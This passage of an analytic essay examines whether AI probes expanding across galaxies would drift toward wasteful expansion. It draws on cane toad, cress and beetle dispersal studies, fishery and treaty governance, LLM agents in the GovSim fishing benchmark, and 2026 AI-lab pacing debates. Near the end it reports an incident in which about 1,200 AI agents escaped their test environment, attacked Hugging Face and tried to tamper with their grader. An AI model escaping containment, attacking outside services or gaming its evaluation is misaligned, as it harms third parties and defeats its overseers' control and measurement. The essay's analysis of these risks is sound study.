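A lot therefore depends on who launches first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest candidates including utilitarians who want to spread happiness, space enthusiasts, religious groups, and people trying to escape a dominant power. If 99 groups out of 100 stay at home, the one that leaves can claim every empty galaxy within reach in a single generation. This selects very strongly for launching, but not for any particular reason to launch, so utilitarians would do as well as a group that loves expansion for its own sake.

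Error correction also only keeps copies of an AI's file accurate. It doesn't help a colony that designs a cleverer AI for its next probes, which has to check that the new AI has the same goals as the old one. Carlsmith's point about actors who don't care whether their successors share their values applies here, because those actors can skip the check. In the illustration of Hanson's model, keeping back 5% of resources slowed a wave by 0.8%. A line that used 5% of its resources for checking would fall one flight behind after about 125 flights.

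The careless lines would gain a lead, but their goals would also drift apart. Some of their descendants would become keener on expansion and stay ahead, while others would lose interest and fall behind. Carelessness could therefore supply the new variety that exact copying removes. This could happen only while there are better minds to design. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving. A colony can then copy what it has, so the careful lines lose almost nothing by being careful.

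### Launching straight to distant galaxies

The number of generations depends on how far a probe can travel before it has to stop and build more. Hanson's colonists make short hops, and at 30 light-years per hop they would need over 3,000 generations to cross the Milky Way.

Armstrong and Sandberg propose launching probes from one solar system to every galaxy within reach. Machines would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors to power the launches. The part of each probe that copies itself might weigh 30 grams, including its AI. The table gives the launch times if the whole swarm powered only the launches, both for that weight and for a more cautious 500 tons.

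| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Launch time, 30 grams | Launch time, 500 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

A probe that reached its target galaxy would build its own swarm there and launch probes to every star at nearly the same time. Almost every star would then be two or three generations from home. In that time, a line with a 10% advantage per generation would grow from 1% of all colonies to about 1.3% at most.

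Armstrong and Sandberg argue, in reply to Hanson, that the short hops he assumes give colonists many generations in which to drift towards rapid expansion with no thought for what they leave behind. With very few generations, the founders could more easily keep all their colonies to the same purpose. They conclude that there would be no tendency to waste resources. This goes a little too far, because founders who were wasteful to begin with would still be wasteful two generations later.

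Having few generations also limits how far the descendants of a faulty copy can spread. Suppose one probe in a million loses its purpose. A faulty probe in the first wave takes one galaxy out of billions, and one in the second wave takes a single star. Across both waves, faulty probes take about two stars in a million, provided they are no better than the others at conquest.

The plan depends heavily on how much dust lies between the galaxies, because the number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with the distance multiplied by the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes per galaxy would be enough to reach the farthest galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, and they allow 40 to be safe. With ten times as much dust, the same journey would take 31 to the tenth power, or more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy.

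If there were ten times as much dust, a civilization could still need only about 31 probes per survivor on each hop by making ten shorter hops instead of one. That could mean ten times as many intergalactic generations, but a line with a 10% advantage would still only increase its share from 1% to 2.6%. Direct launch is a strong objection to selection for slight differences in speed, because the estimated number of hops would have to be too low by a factor of a hundred or more for such differences to matter much.

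### When a means becomes an end

An instrumental aim is one an actor pursues because it helps with something else, while a final aim is one it pursues for its own sake. For a patient expander, acquiring galaxies is an instrumental aim. But someone who has saved carefully for forty years may find, once retired, that they can't bear to spend the money. Similarly, if a colony's mind learns from experience, it might come to want expansion for its own sake after a billion years of expanding. Error-correcting codes wouldn't prevent this, because they repair corrupted data and this change would come from learning.

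Millidge's account of human values suggests how people can come to value something for its own sake when it was first only useful. On this account, curiosity and play evolved because animals that explore learn useful things, but people also enjoy crosswords, which teach them little of use. People also learned rules that helped them cooperate, and taught those rules to their children. Over generations they turned the rules into abstract ideals such as honour and duty, which many now value for their own sake.

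Millidge expects that only minds that can't calculate every move will need values like these. By this reasoning, a very intelligent colony might keep treating expansion as a means, while a small, cheap probe that ran on learned habits would be more likely to treat it as an end in itself. This argument is only an analogy with humans. Designers might also be able to prevent learning from changing the final goal, if they know how to build such a mind.

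Drift of this kind could matter even if it made no line expand faster. Suppose that in each generation 1% of patient lines lose their original purpose for expanding but keep expanding at the same speed, and that none ever regain it. After two generations, 98% still have their original purpose. After 150, the number of hops in Dai's picture of intergalactic travel, 22% still have it, and after 630, only 0.2% do. For 99% of lines to keep their purpose for 150 generations, fewer than about one in 15,000 could lose it per generation.

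Forgetting their purpose seems a more serious danger to patient expanders than the tiny loss of speed that Shulman estimated. It can spread without selection, because a line of AI systems that forgets its purpose but keeps expanding has no obvious reason to acquire another.

### The toads that sped up

Animals offer some evidence of how quickly a tendency to spread can evolve. In 1935, people released cane toads in north-eastern Queensland, Australia, to eat insect pests. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) reports that the toads advanced by at most 15 km a year in the early decades and by 55 to 60 km a year some 80 years after their release. Toads in long-settled areas move less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the front move more than 200.

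One likely cause is spatial sorting. The toads that travel farthest end up together at the edge, where they breed with one another. If their young inherit the tendency, the next generation at the edge starts out faster. The young may also do well there because fewer neighbours compete with them for food.

The toads seem to inherit their drive to expand. Hudson and colleagues cite studies in which young toads raised under the same conditions differed in how far and how straight they travelled, depending on where their parents came from. *The accelerating anuran* reports that differences in hopping also persist in toads raised in captivity.

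Their bodies have changed too. Hudson and colleagues scanned 55 toads from the two ends of the range and found that, allowing for body size, those from the front had upper arms about 9% longer and lower legs about 12% shorter. The researchers think this build suits steady, short bounds better than single large leaps. Toads at the front also often have spinal arthritis, which may be a result of their speed.

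Selection didn't push every trait steadily in one direction, though. *It is lonely at the front* reports that the toads' legs became relatively shorter as the invasion crossed Australia, then longer again near the front.

The cane toad invasion of Australia had no control population that couldn't evolve, so easier terrain could have accounted for some of the acceleration. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* notes that field studies have generally had to rely on less direct evidence than laboratory experiments.

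### Plants and beetles with controls

In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) used thale cress, a small weed that mostly fertilizes itself, so its offspring are almost clones. They sowed 14 strains in equal numbers at one end of a row of pots and let them spread for six generations. In the control rows, they replaced each generation's seedlings with plants drawn at random from the original mixture. This kept the number of plants in each pot the same but prevented the fastest-spreading strains from building up at the front.

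When the pots stood side by side, the evolving plants spread 11% farther than the controls, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the gaps between pots were 12 times the average distance a seed travels, the evolving plants spread three times as far as the controls. Strains at the front tended to be taller in the rows with wider gaps. They were also better competitors, and Williams and colleagues think this helped because plants had to do well in a crowded pot before their seeds could cross a wide gap.

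This experiment is the closest of these to exact copying. The 14 strains hardly changed. The results came from changes in where each strain was found, which required no new mutations and happened within six generations.

Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let bean beetles spread along rows of dishes containing black-eyed peas. In nine of the 18 rows, they mixed up all the beetles after each round of movement and put them back at random, with the same number of each sex in each dish as before. After ten generations, the beetles in the other nine rows had spread 8.9% farther on average. These beetles travelled farther when tested afterwards but didn't produce more young.

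Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, ran a similar experiment with flour beetles and found 6% faster spread over eight generations. When uncrowded, descendants of beetles from the edge dispersed about 35% more than those from shuffled rows, though the margin of error just includes no difference. Populations of the edge descendants also grew about 10% more slowly.

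| Experiment | Generations | Gain over controls | Differences between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cress, no gaps | 6 | 11% farther | Smaller than in controls |
| Cress, widest gaps | 6 | 200% farther | Smaller |
| Bean beetles | 10 | 8.9% farther | Much larger |
| Flour beetles | 8 | 6% faster | Larger |

The slower growth of the flour beetles shows that selection at a frontier doesn't improve every trait that would help a population expand. A few beetles start each new settlement, so harmful genes can spread because the founders happened to carry them, which biologists call gene surfing. This may also explain why the bean beetle runs differed so much. Most of the evolving rows expanded faster than most of the shuffled ones, but the two slowest rows were evolving ones.

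Ochocki and Miller suggest that breeding explains why the cress behaved differently from the beetles. Beetles mix their genes when they mate, so chance can produce a different combination at the front in each run. In a mixture of clones, the fastest line will probably take over the front every time. Programs that copy themselves exactly resemble the cress in this respect.

### Fast eaters and thrifty eaters

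Selection for faster spread needn't favour waste. Some microbes can use food quickly and wastefully or slowly and efficiently. For example, yeast with plenty of sugar turns much of it into alcohol, which lets the yeast grow fast but leaves most of the sugar's energy unused.

In a hypothetical flask with 1,000 units of food, one cell of a fast strain competes with one cell of a thrifty strain. The fast strain doubles every hour and makes one cell from each unit of food, while the thrifty strain doubles every two hours and makes three. The food runs out after about ten hours, when there are about 990 fast cells and 31 thrifty ones. The thrifty strain's share has fallen from half to 3%, despite its more efficient use of food, because the fast strain ate most of the food before the thrifty strain could.

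The result can reverse if each cell starts in its own droplet with 1,000 units of food. The fast strain grows to about 1,000 cells per droplet and the thrifty strain to about 3,000. Mixing the cells and starting new droplets from single cells chosen at random then raises the thrifty strain's share from 50% to 75%. After five rounds, its share is over 99%.

Separation isn't enough, because the thrifty strain needs about 23 hours to finish its food. If the droplets are mixed after ten hours, it has only 32 cells per droplet and loses badly. Restraint therefore survives in this example when neighbours can't take the food and the cells stay separated until they finish it.

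Stars in Hanson's model are like droplets because their owners can defend them. Colonists at the front still have to leave early to claim the next star, so selection there favours faster colonists. Settlers behind the front can stay until they have used everything, so selection could favour thrift among them.

Even at the edge of an expanding population, those that spread fastest may not be those that consume the most. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, found that populations spreading through laboratory landscapes evolved to disperse more. The populations were denser at the margins than in the long-settled core, the opposite of what existing theory suggested. Fronhofer and Altermatt suggest that greater dispersal traded off against foraging, so the populations at the margins fed more "prudently".

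### From beetles to programs

The cress experiment weakens the idea that error correction alone would protect a civilization from selection. Selection among fourteen fixed types changed the front in six generations, and the effect was largest where the gaps were wide, as they are between stars. But engineers can test many designs at home and give every probe the best one rather than start with random strains, so selection would have much less to improve.

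Whether a goal spreads can depend on the traits inherited with it. In the cress, each strain passed on its height, seeds and competitive ability together. A program that copies itself whole likewise passes on its goals together with its engine designs. If the group with the best engine happens to want a galaxy full of chess sets, that goal will spread even though it does nothing for speed. If groups trade engine designs, those with other goals can travel just as fast, and the chess-set goal loses its advantage.

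The same expansion can also produce different behaviour in different places. When uncrowded, flour beetles from the edge dispersed 92% more than those from the core, and shuffled beetles fell in between. Beetles that tended to stay put had gathered in the core, while those that tended to disperse had gathered at the edge. This is consistent with Hanson's later picture of racers at the front and settlers behind them.

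The living populations in these experiments could evolve only because their founders already differed in how far they travelled. An equivalent experiment with AI agents could begin with 14 agents that differ in how much of their earnings they reinvest. Agents that earned more would buy more computing time and run more copies of themselves. In the control runs, the experimenters would replace each new copy with one of the original 14 agents, chosen at random. If agents that reinvested heavily became common only in the runs without this replacement, that would be good evidence of selection.

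In further runs, the agents could train their own successors, to measure how quickly goals drift when copying isn't exact. The experimenters could then give the surviving agents a task that extra computing time can't help with. An agent that bought computing time only as a means to other goals should stop buying it. If it kept buying more, and habit didn't explain why, expansion might have become a goal in itself.

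## How far rivals over a shared resource have restrained themselves

Much like the empty star systems in Hanson's model, fish in the open sea belong to nobody until someone takes them. Fishing fleets have competed for them many times, and while some kept fishing until the fish were nearly gone, others stopped in time.

### Fishing until the profit is gone

The economist H. Scott Gordon explained in 1954 why an open fishery attracts boats until none of them makes a profit. Suppose a bay can hold 10,000 tonnes of fish, and a stock of X tonnes grows by 0.4 × X × (1 − X/10,000) a year. Each boat catches 1% of the stock a year, sells its catch for $2,000 a tonne and costs $40,000 a year to run, including wages. The table shows the equilibrium for different numbers of boats.

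| Boats | Fish in the bay (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Profit per boat | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 | 960 | $80,000 | $1,280,000 |
| 17 | 5,750 | 978 | $75,000 | $1,275,000 |
| 24 | 4,000 | 960 | $40,000 | $960,000 |
| 32 | 2,000 | 640 | $0 | $0 |

Sixteen boats earn the largest total profit. The owner of a seventeenth gains $75,000 by joining, while the other sixteen lose $5,000 each, or $80,000 in all. Because that loss falls on the others, the owner joins, and more follow until there are 32 boats, twice as many as the bay needs. Together they catch a third less fish than the original sixteen did. This is burning in the sense used for Hanson's race, and better technology makes it worse. If boats cost half as much to run, owners would keep joining until only 1,000 tonnes of fish were left.

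Trawlers from many countries caught about 810,000 tonnes of northern cod off Newfoundland in 1968. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and set quotas, but these did not stop the overfishing. As cod became scarcer they crowded together, so boats still filled their nets, and scientists who relied partly on those catches greatly overestimated the stock. In 1989 the scientists advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes, but the government set 235,000 because so many people needed the work. It closed the fishery in 1992, when the spawning stock had fallen to about 1% of its former size, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The government lifted the ban only in 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

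Restraint looked even less likely for bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, because more than fifty governments had to agree on the limits. For 2007, the governments' scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes, the governments allowed 29,500, and boats took an estimated 61,000. The governments then cut the quota to 12,900 tonnes for 2011, and the boats roughly kept to it. The stock recovered so well that the quota for 2023 was over 40,000 tonnes.

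The governments fishing for tuna had no authority above them, whereas one government controlled most of Canada's cod. The risk of the fleets losing their market seems to have helped the tuna. In 2010 governments considered banning all international trade in the fish, which could have cost the fleets more than the cuts did. They rejected the ban by 68 votes to 20, but someone could have proposed it again if the stock had kept shrinking. Cheating had also become harder. Most of the fish passed through fattening farms on their way to Japan, so inspectors could check documents in a few places, and large boats carried observers. A large generation of fish born in 2003 also helped.

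Quotas can also end a race when the fish aren't in danger. By the early 1990s, so many boats were after Alaskan halibut that officials opened the season for only two or three days a year, and crews went out whatever the weather. In 1995 each owner received a share of the total catch. Nobody could take another owner's share by getting there first, and the season lengthened to about eight months. This is the closest example of dividing a resource before rivals compete for it. It worked because coastguards and fish buyers could enforce the shares.

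### What Ostrom's villages had

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without a private owner or a distant government running them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. The resource has clear boundaries, and everyone knows who may use it. The rules suit local conditions, and the users have a say in changing them. Monitors who answer to the users check what everyone takes, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and people can settle disputes easily. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules. Large commons also have several layers of organization.

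One of her examples is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule recorded in 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine.

Many AI systems could agree on the boundary of a power grid or a supply of chips, but agreeing on who counts as a member would be harder. One system can run as a single copy or as a million, so giving every member an equal share would reward copying. Törbel avoided a similar problem by limiting each family's cows according to how much hay it had. AI systems could base allowances on something equally hard to multiply, such as the number of chips each owned when the agreement began. The first condition fails altogether in interstellar space unless somebody can keep newcomers out.

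Monitoring might be easier than it was in the Alps. A power company can tell when a data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and in space all the energy an industry uses eventually leaves as heat that others can see. But others can learn only how much energy somebody is using this way, and little about its purpose, which matters if the agreement bans only certain kinds of research or weapon.

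Small first penalties seem the hardest condition to meet. They work in a village because one extra cow does little damage, and because the offender may have had a bad year and will still be living next door. An AI system that doubled its industry every year and escaped notice for three years would be eight times its original size by the time the others tried to penalize it. Light penalties would therefore need very quick detection. A system that had already left for another star would be out of reach, like Hanson's defectors.

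### Antarctica and outer space

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. The treaty freezes these claims without accepting or rejecting them, so nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its case. This removes much of the reason to race, because a country no longer wins land by arriving first and building the biggest base. The treaty also bans military activity and lets the main members inspect one another's stations at any time.

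The members of the Antarctic Treaty gave up little by not mining, because ice about two kilometres thick covers most of Antarctica and nobody has ever run a profitable mine there. When mining began to look possible, they spent six years negotiating rules to allow it, and finished in 1988. The plan failed because Australia and France refused to sign. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining with no expiry date, though any of the main members can ask for a review after 2048. In 2024 British MPs heard evidence that Russian ships had surveyed the seabed off Antarctica for oil. Russia says the surveys are scientific.

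Krill, the small crustaceans that whales and penguins eat, are a better test, because boats can sell them now. The countries that manage the Southern Ocean cap the catch around the Antarctic Peninsula and nearby islands at 620,000 tonnes a year. They also had a rule that spread the catch out so that boats wouldn't take it all from the same feeding grounds, but in 2024 they failed to agree on renewing it. In 2025 the boats reached the cap for the first time, and the fishery closed early. The cap held even when it meant boats had to stop fishing, but it is only around 1% of the estimated stock, and the stricter rule lapsed.

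The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or any other part of space by any means. It does not settle whether a company may keep what it extracts. A 2015 US law lets citizens own and sell material they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than fifty countries, but not China or Russia, have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, which are based on the same view and allow "safety zones" around a site. A separate 1979 agreement calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but none of the leading space powers has joined it.

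Restraint in space has also cost countries almost nothing so far. None of them gave up a profitable mine by signing the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, and retrieving material from space is still expensive. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost over a billion dollars and brought back 121.6 grams of asteroid, or nearly $10 million a gram.

The American reading of the treaty would also treat asteroids much like fishing grounds, since nobody may own the place but anyone may keep what they take from it. The same rule led to 32 boats in the bay. The ban on national claims also makes it hard for governments to divide up space before anyone leaves Earth. The treaty therefore stopped a race for territory but may have allowed a race for resources.

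### Language models at the lake

The best-known test of how AI systems manage a shared resource is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its standard form, five copies of the same language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit, and the agents discuss what happened. The simulation lasts 12 months unless the fish run out. Other versions use a pasture or a limit on pollution.

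If the five agents take 10 tonnes of fish each, 50 are left, and the lake is full again next month. Most of the models tested in 2024 couldn't keep this up. The best one kept the fish alive to the end in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did worse when they couldn't talk to one another, and better when given a hint about what would happen if everybody took the same amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives one reason such a hint might help: the agents may be failing to predict the long-term effects of their own catch.

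One agent taking slightly more than the others is enough to ruin the lake. Suppose four agents take 10 tonnes each a month and a newcomer takes 12. The lake holds 96 tonnes at the start of the second month, then 88, then 72. By the fifth month it holds 40, and the five agents want 52. The others could prevent this by taking 9.5 tonnes each. If the newcomer took 30, they would have to cut back to 5 each. This would reward the newcomer with six times the catch of each of the others, much as the cautious player in Dai's contest gives way to one that doesn't mind waste.

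The newcomer may get more by holding back than by grabbing everything at once. If the others take 40 tonnes in the first month, it can take the remaining 60, but taking 10 a month would give it 120 over the year. Grabbing everything makes sense only if it expects the lake to last less than six months anyway. So the result depends more on trust than on generosity, which may be why talking helps.

The 2024 results mix several possible causes of failure, and some newer designs separate them. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the conversation and the hint, so agents have to coordinate by watching one another's past catches. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a lake that shrinks. Each agent needs 7 tonnes a month, and one that falls short after using up its savings drops out for good. In the harshest version, the lake can eventually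 supply only 28 tonnes, enough for four of the five agents. Better fishing can't make up the shortfall, so the agents have to find more outside the lake, live on less or lose a member.

These are still weak grounds for predicting what the strongest AI systems would do. The agents in each group usually run on the same model, which makes them unlike rivals with different goals. The models can also be old. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an August study of how relationships between agents affect their cooperation, used GPT-4.1 and other models that newer systems have long overtaken. A better model would probably make fewer mistakes about how fish stocks regrow, which could raise its score without making it any more willing to give something up.

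Fish also grow back, unlike stars, so an agent who leaves some in the lake will have more to catch next month. An agent who leaves a star system alone may just be leaving it to a rival. Selfish agents at the lake therefore have a reason for restraint that Hanson's colonists wouldn't have.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that current agents can cooperate well for a bad purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Agents like these might share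 a resource well among themselves while leaving none for anyone else.

### The AI companies in 2026

The companies that build these systems face the same problem as the fishing fleets, and in 2026 they began to discuss it openly. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This makes sense for a single company, because pausing while level with a rival mostly gives the rival the lead. But companies are also most tempted to cut corners when they are level.

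In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The tuna governments needed much the same tools. As Fortune (2026) described them, the tools for AI would have to verify that a slowdown was really happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

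Several companies did hold back that year, but nearly always on their own.

| Month in 2026 | Step | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| August | Two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training, with its largest planned run on hold | OpenAI |
| September | Independent evaluators working inside the company | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| September | Pause in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI |
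| September | White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Six companies and the US government |
| November | Delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model | Anthropic |

OpenAI paused because its own systems had become hard to control. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack forced the company to stop training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In an August post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company wrote that the risks of testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. These pauses show that a company will give up some time when its own systems are dangerous, but not that it would do so to save its rivals from a race.

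In his September essay, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic alone would give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Altman promised to match the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, also endorsed the call, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose not to release what they had developed. Holding back releases would protect the public for a while but would do little to end a race inside the laboratories.

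Acting alone has put companies at a real but modest disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls the September pause "a real competitive cost" and complains that the company doesn't know whether others keep comparable standards. By early December OpenAI had nevertheless released a new leading model, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, names as GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic announced its six-week delay on the same day as OpenAI's post and said no particular incident had prompted it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The same report cites an estimate by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as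 a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day. Index funds had to buy the shares at the close, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but it gives little reason to think they feared it would ruin the company.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay, though. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic was the only source for the original November date and alone decides when it is ready to start. The evaluators might eventually provide this check, but the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies haven't given them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI has proposed a common measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece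 of text. It has published its own figures and wants companies to show that they can still monitor their models before they pass an agreed level. A shared measure is a good start, as tonnes were for tuna, but OpenAI's figures are self-reported, as the fleets' catches were in 2007.

The companies also lacked one of Ostrom's less obvious conditions, that outside authorities let the users of a resource make their own rules. Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat an agreement to slow down as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. Users of the main chatbots have already sued, claiming that such an agreement has existed since July and makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*. The July statement they cite asks the government to act and contains no agreement between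 companies. But a company's lawyers might reasonably advise against going much further without an antitrust exemption.

Critics on the right also see a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies while established ones could afford to comply. Fishing quotas draw a similar complaint, because governments usually give them to boats that already fish and newcomers have to buy their way in. The complaint is fair about who benefits, but it gives no reason to think the race would end without limits on entry, since unrestricted entry emptied the bay.

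Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Chinese state media described the proposal as a way to hold China back. Trump's fear may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held back each new model for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Colonists racing for empty stars wouldn't have this protection if they slowed down, because their rivals could reach those stars without learning from them.

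Amodei now wants the law to impose restraints that companies can't easily arrange among themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for compulsory testing, evaluators inside every leading company, and speed limits on using AI to build its successors, but still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed independent monitors and emergency shutdowns, and that a member of Congress has published a revised federal bill.

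The White House has so far preferred the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, it must have minimum standards for its internal controls and is to aim for an independent committee of its board to review its compliance. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may go.
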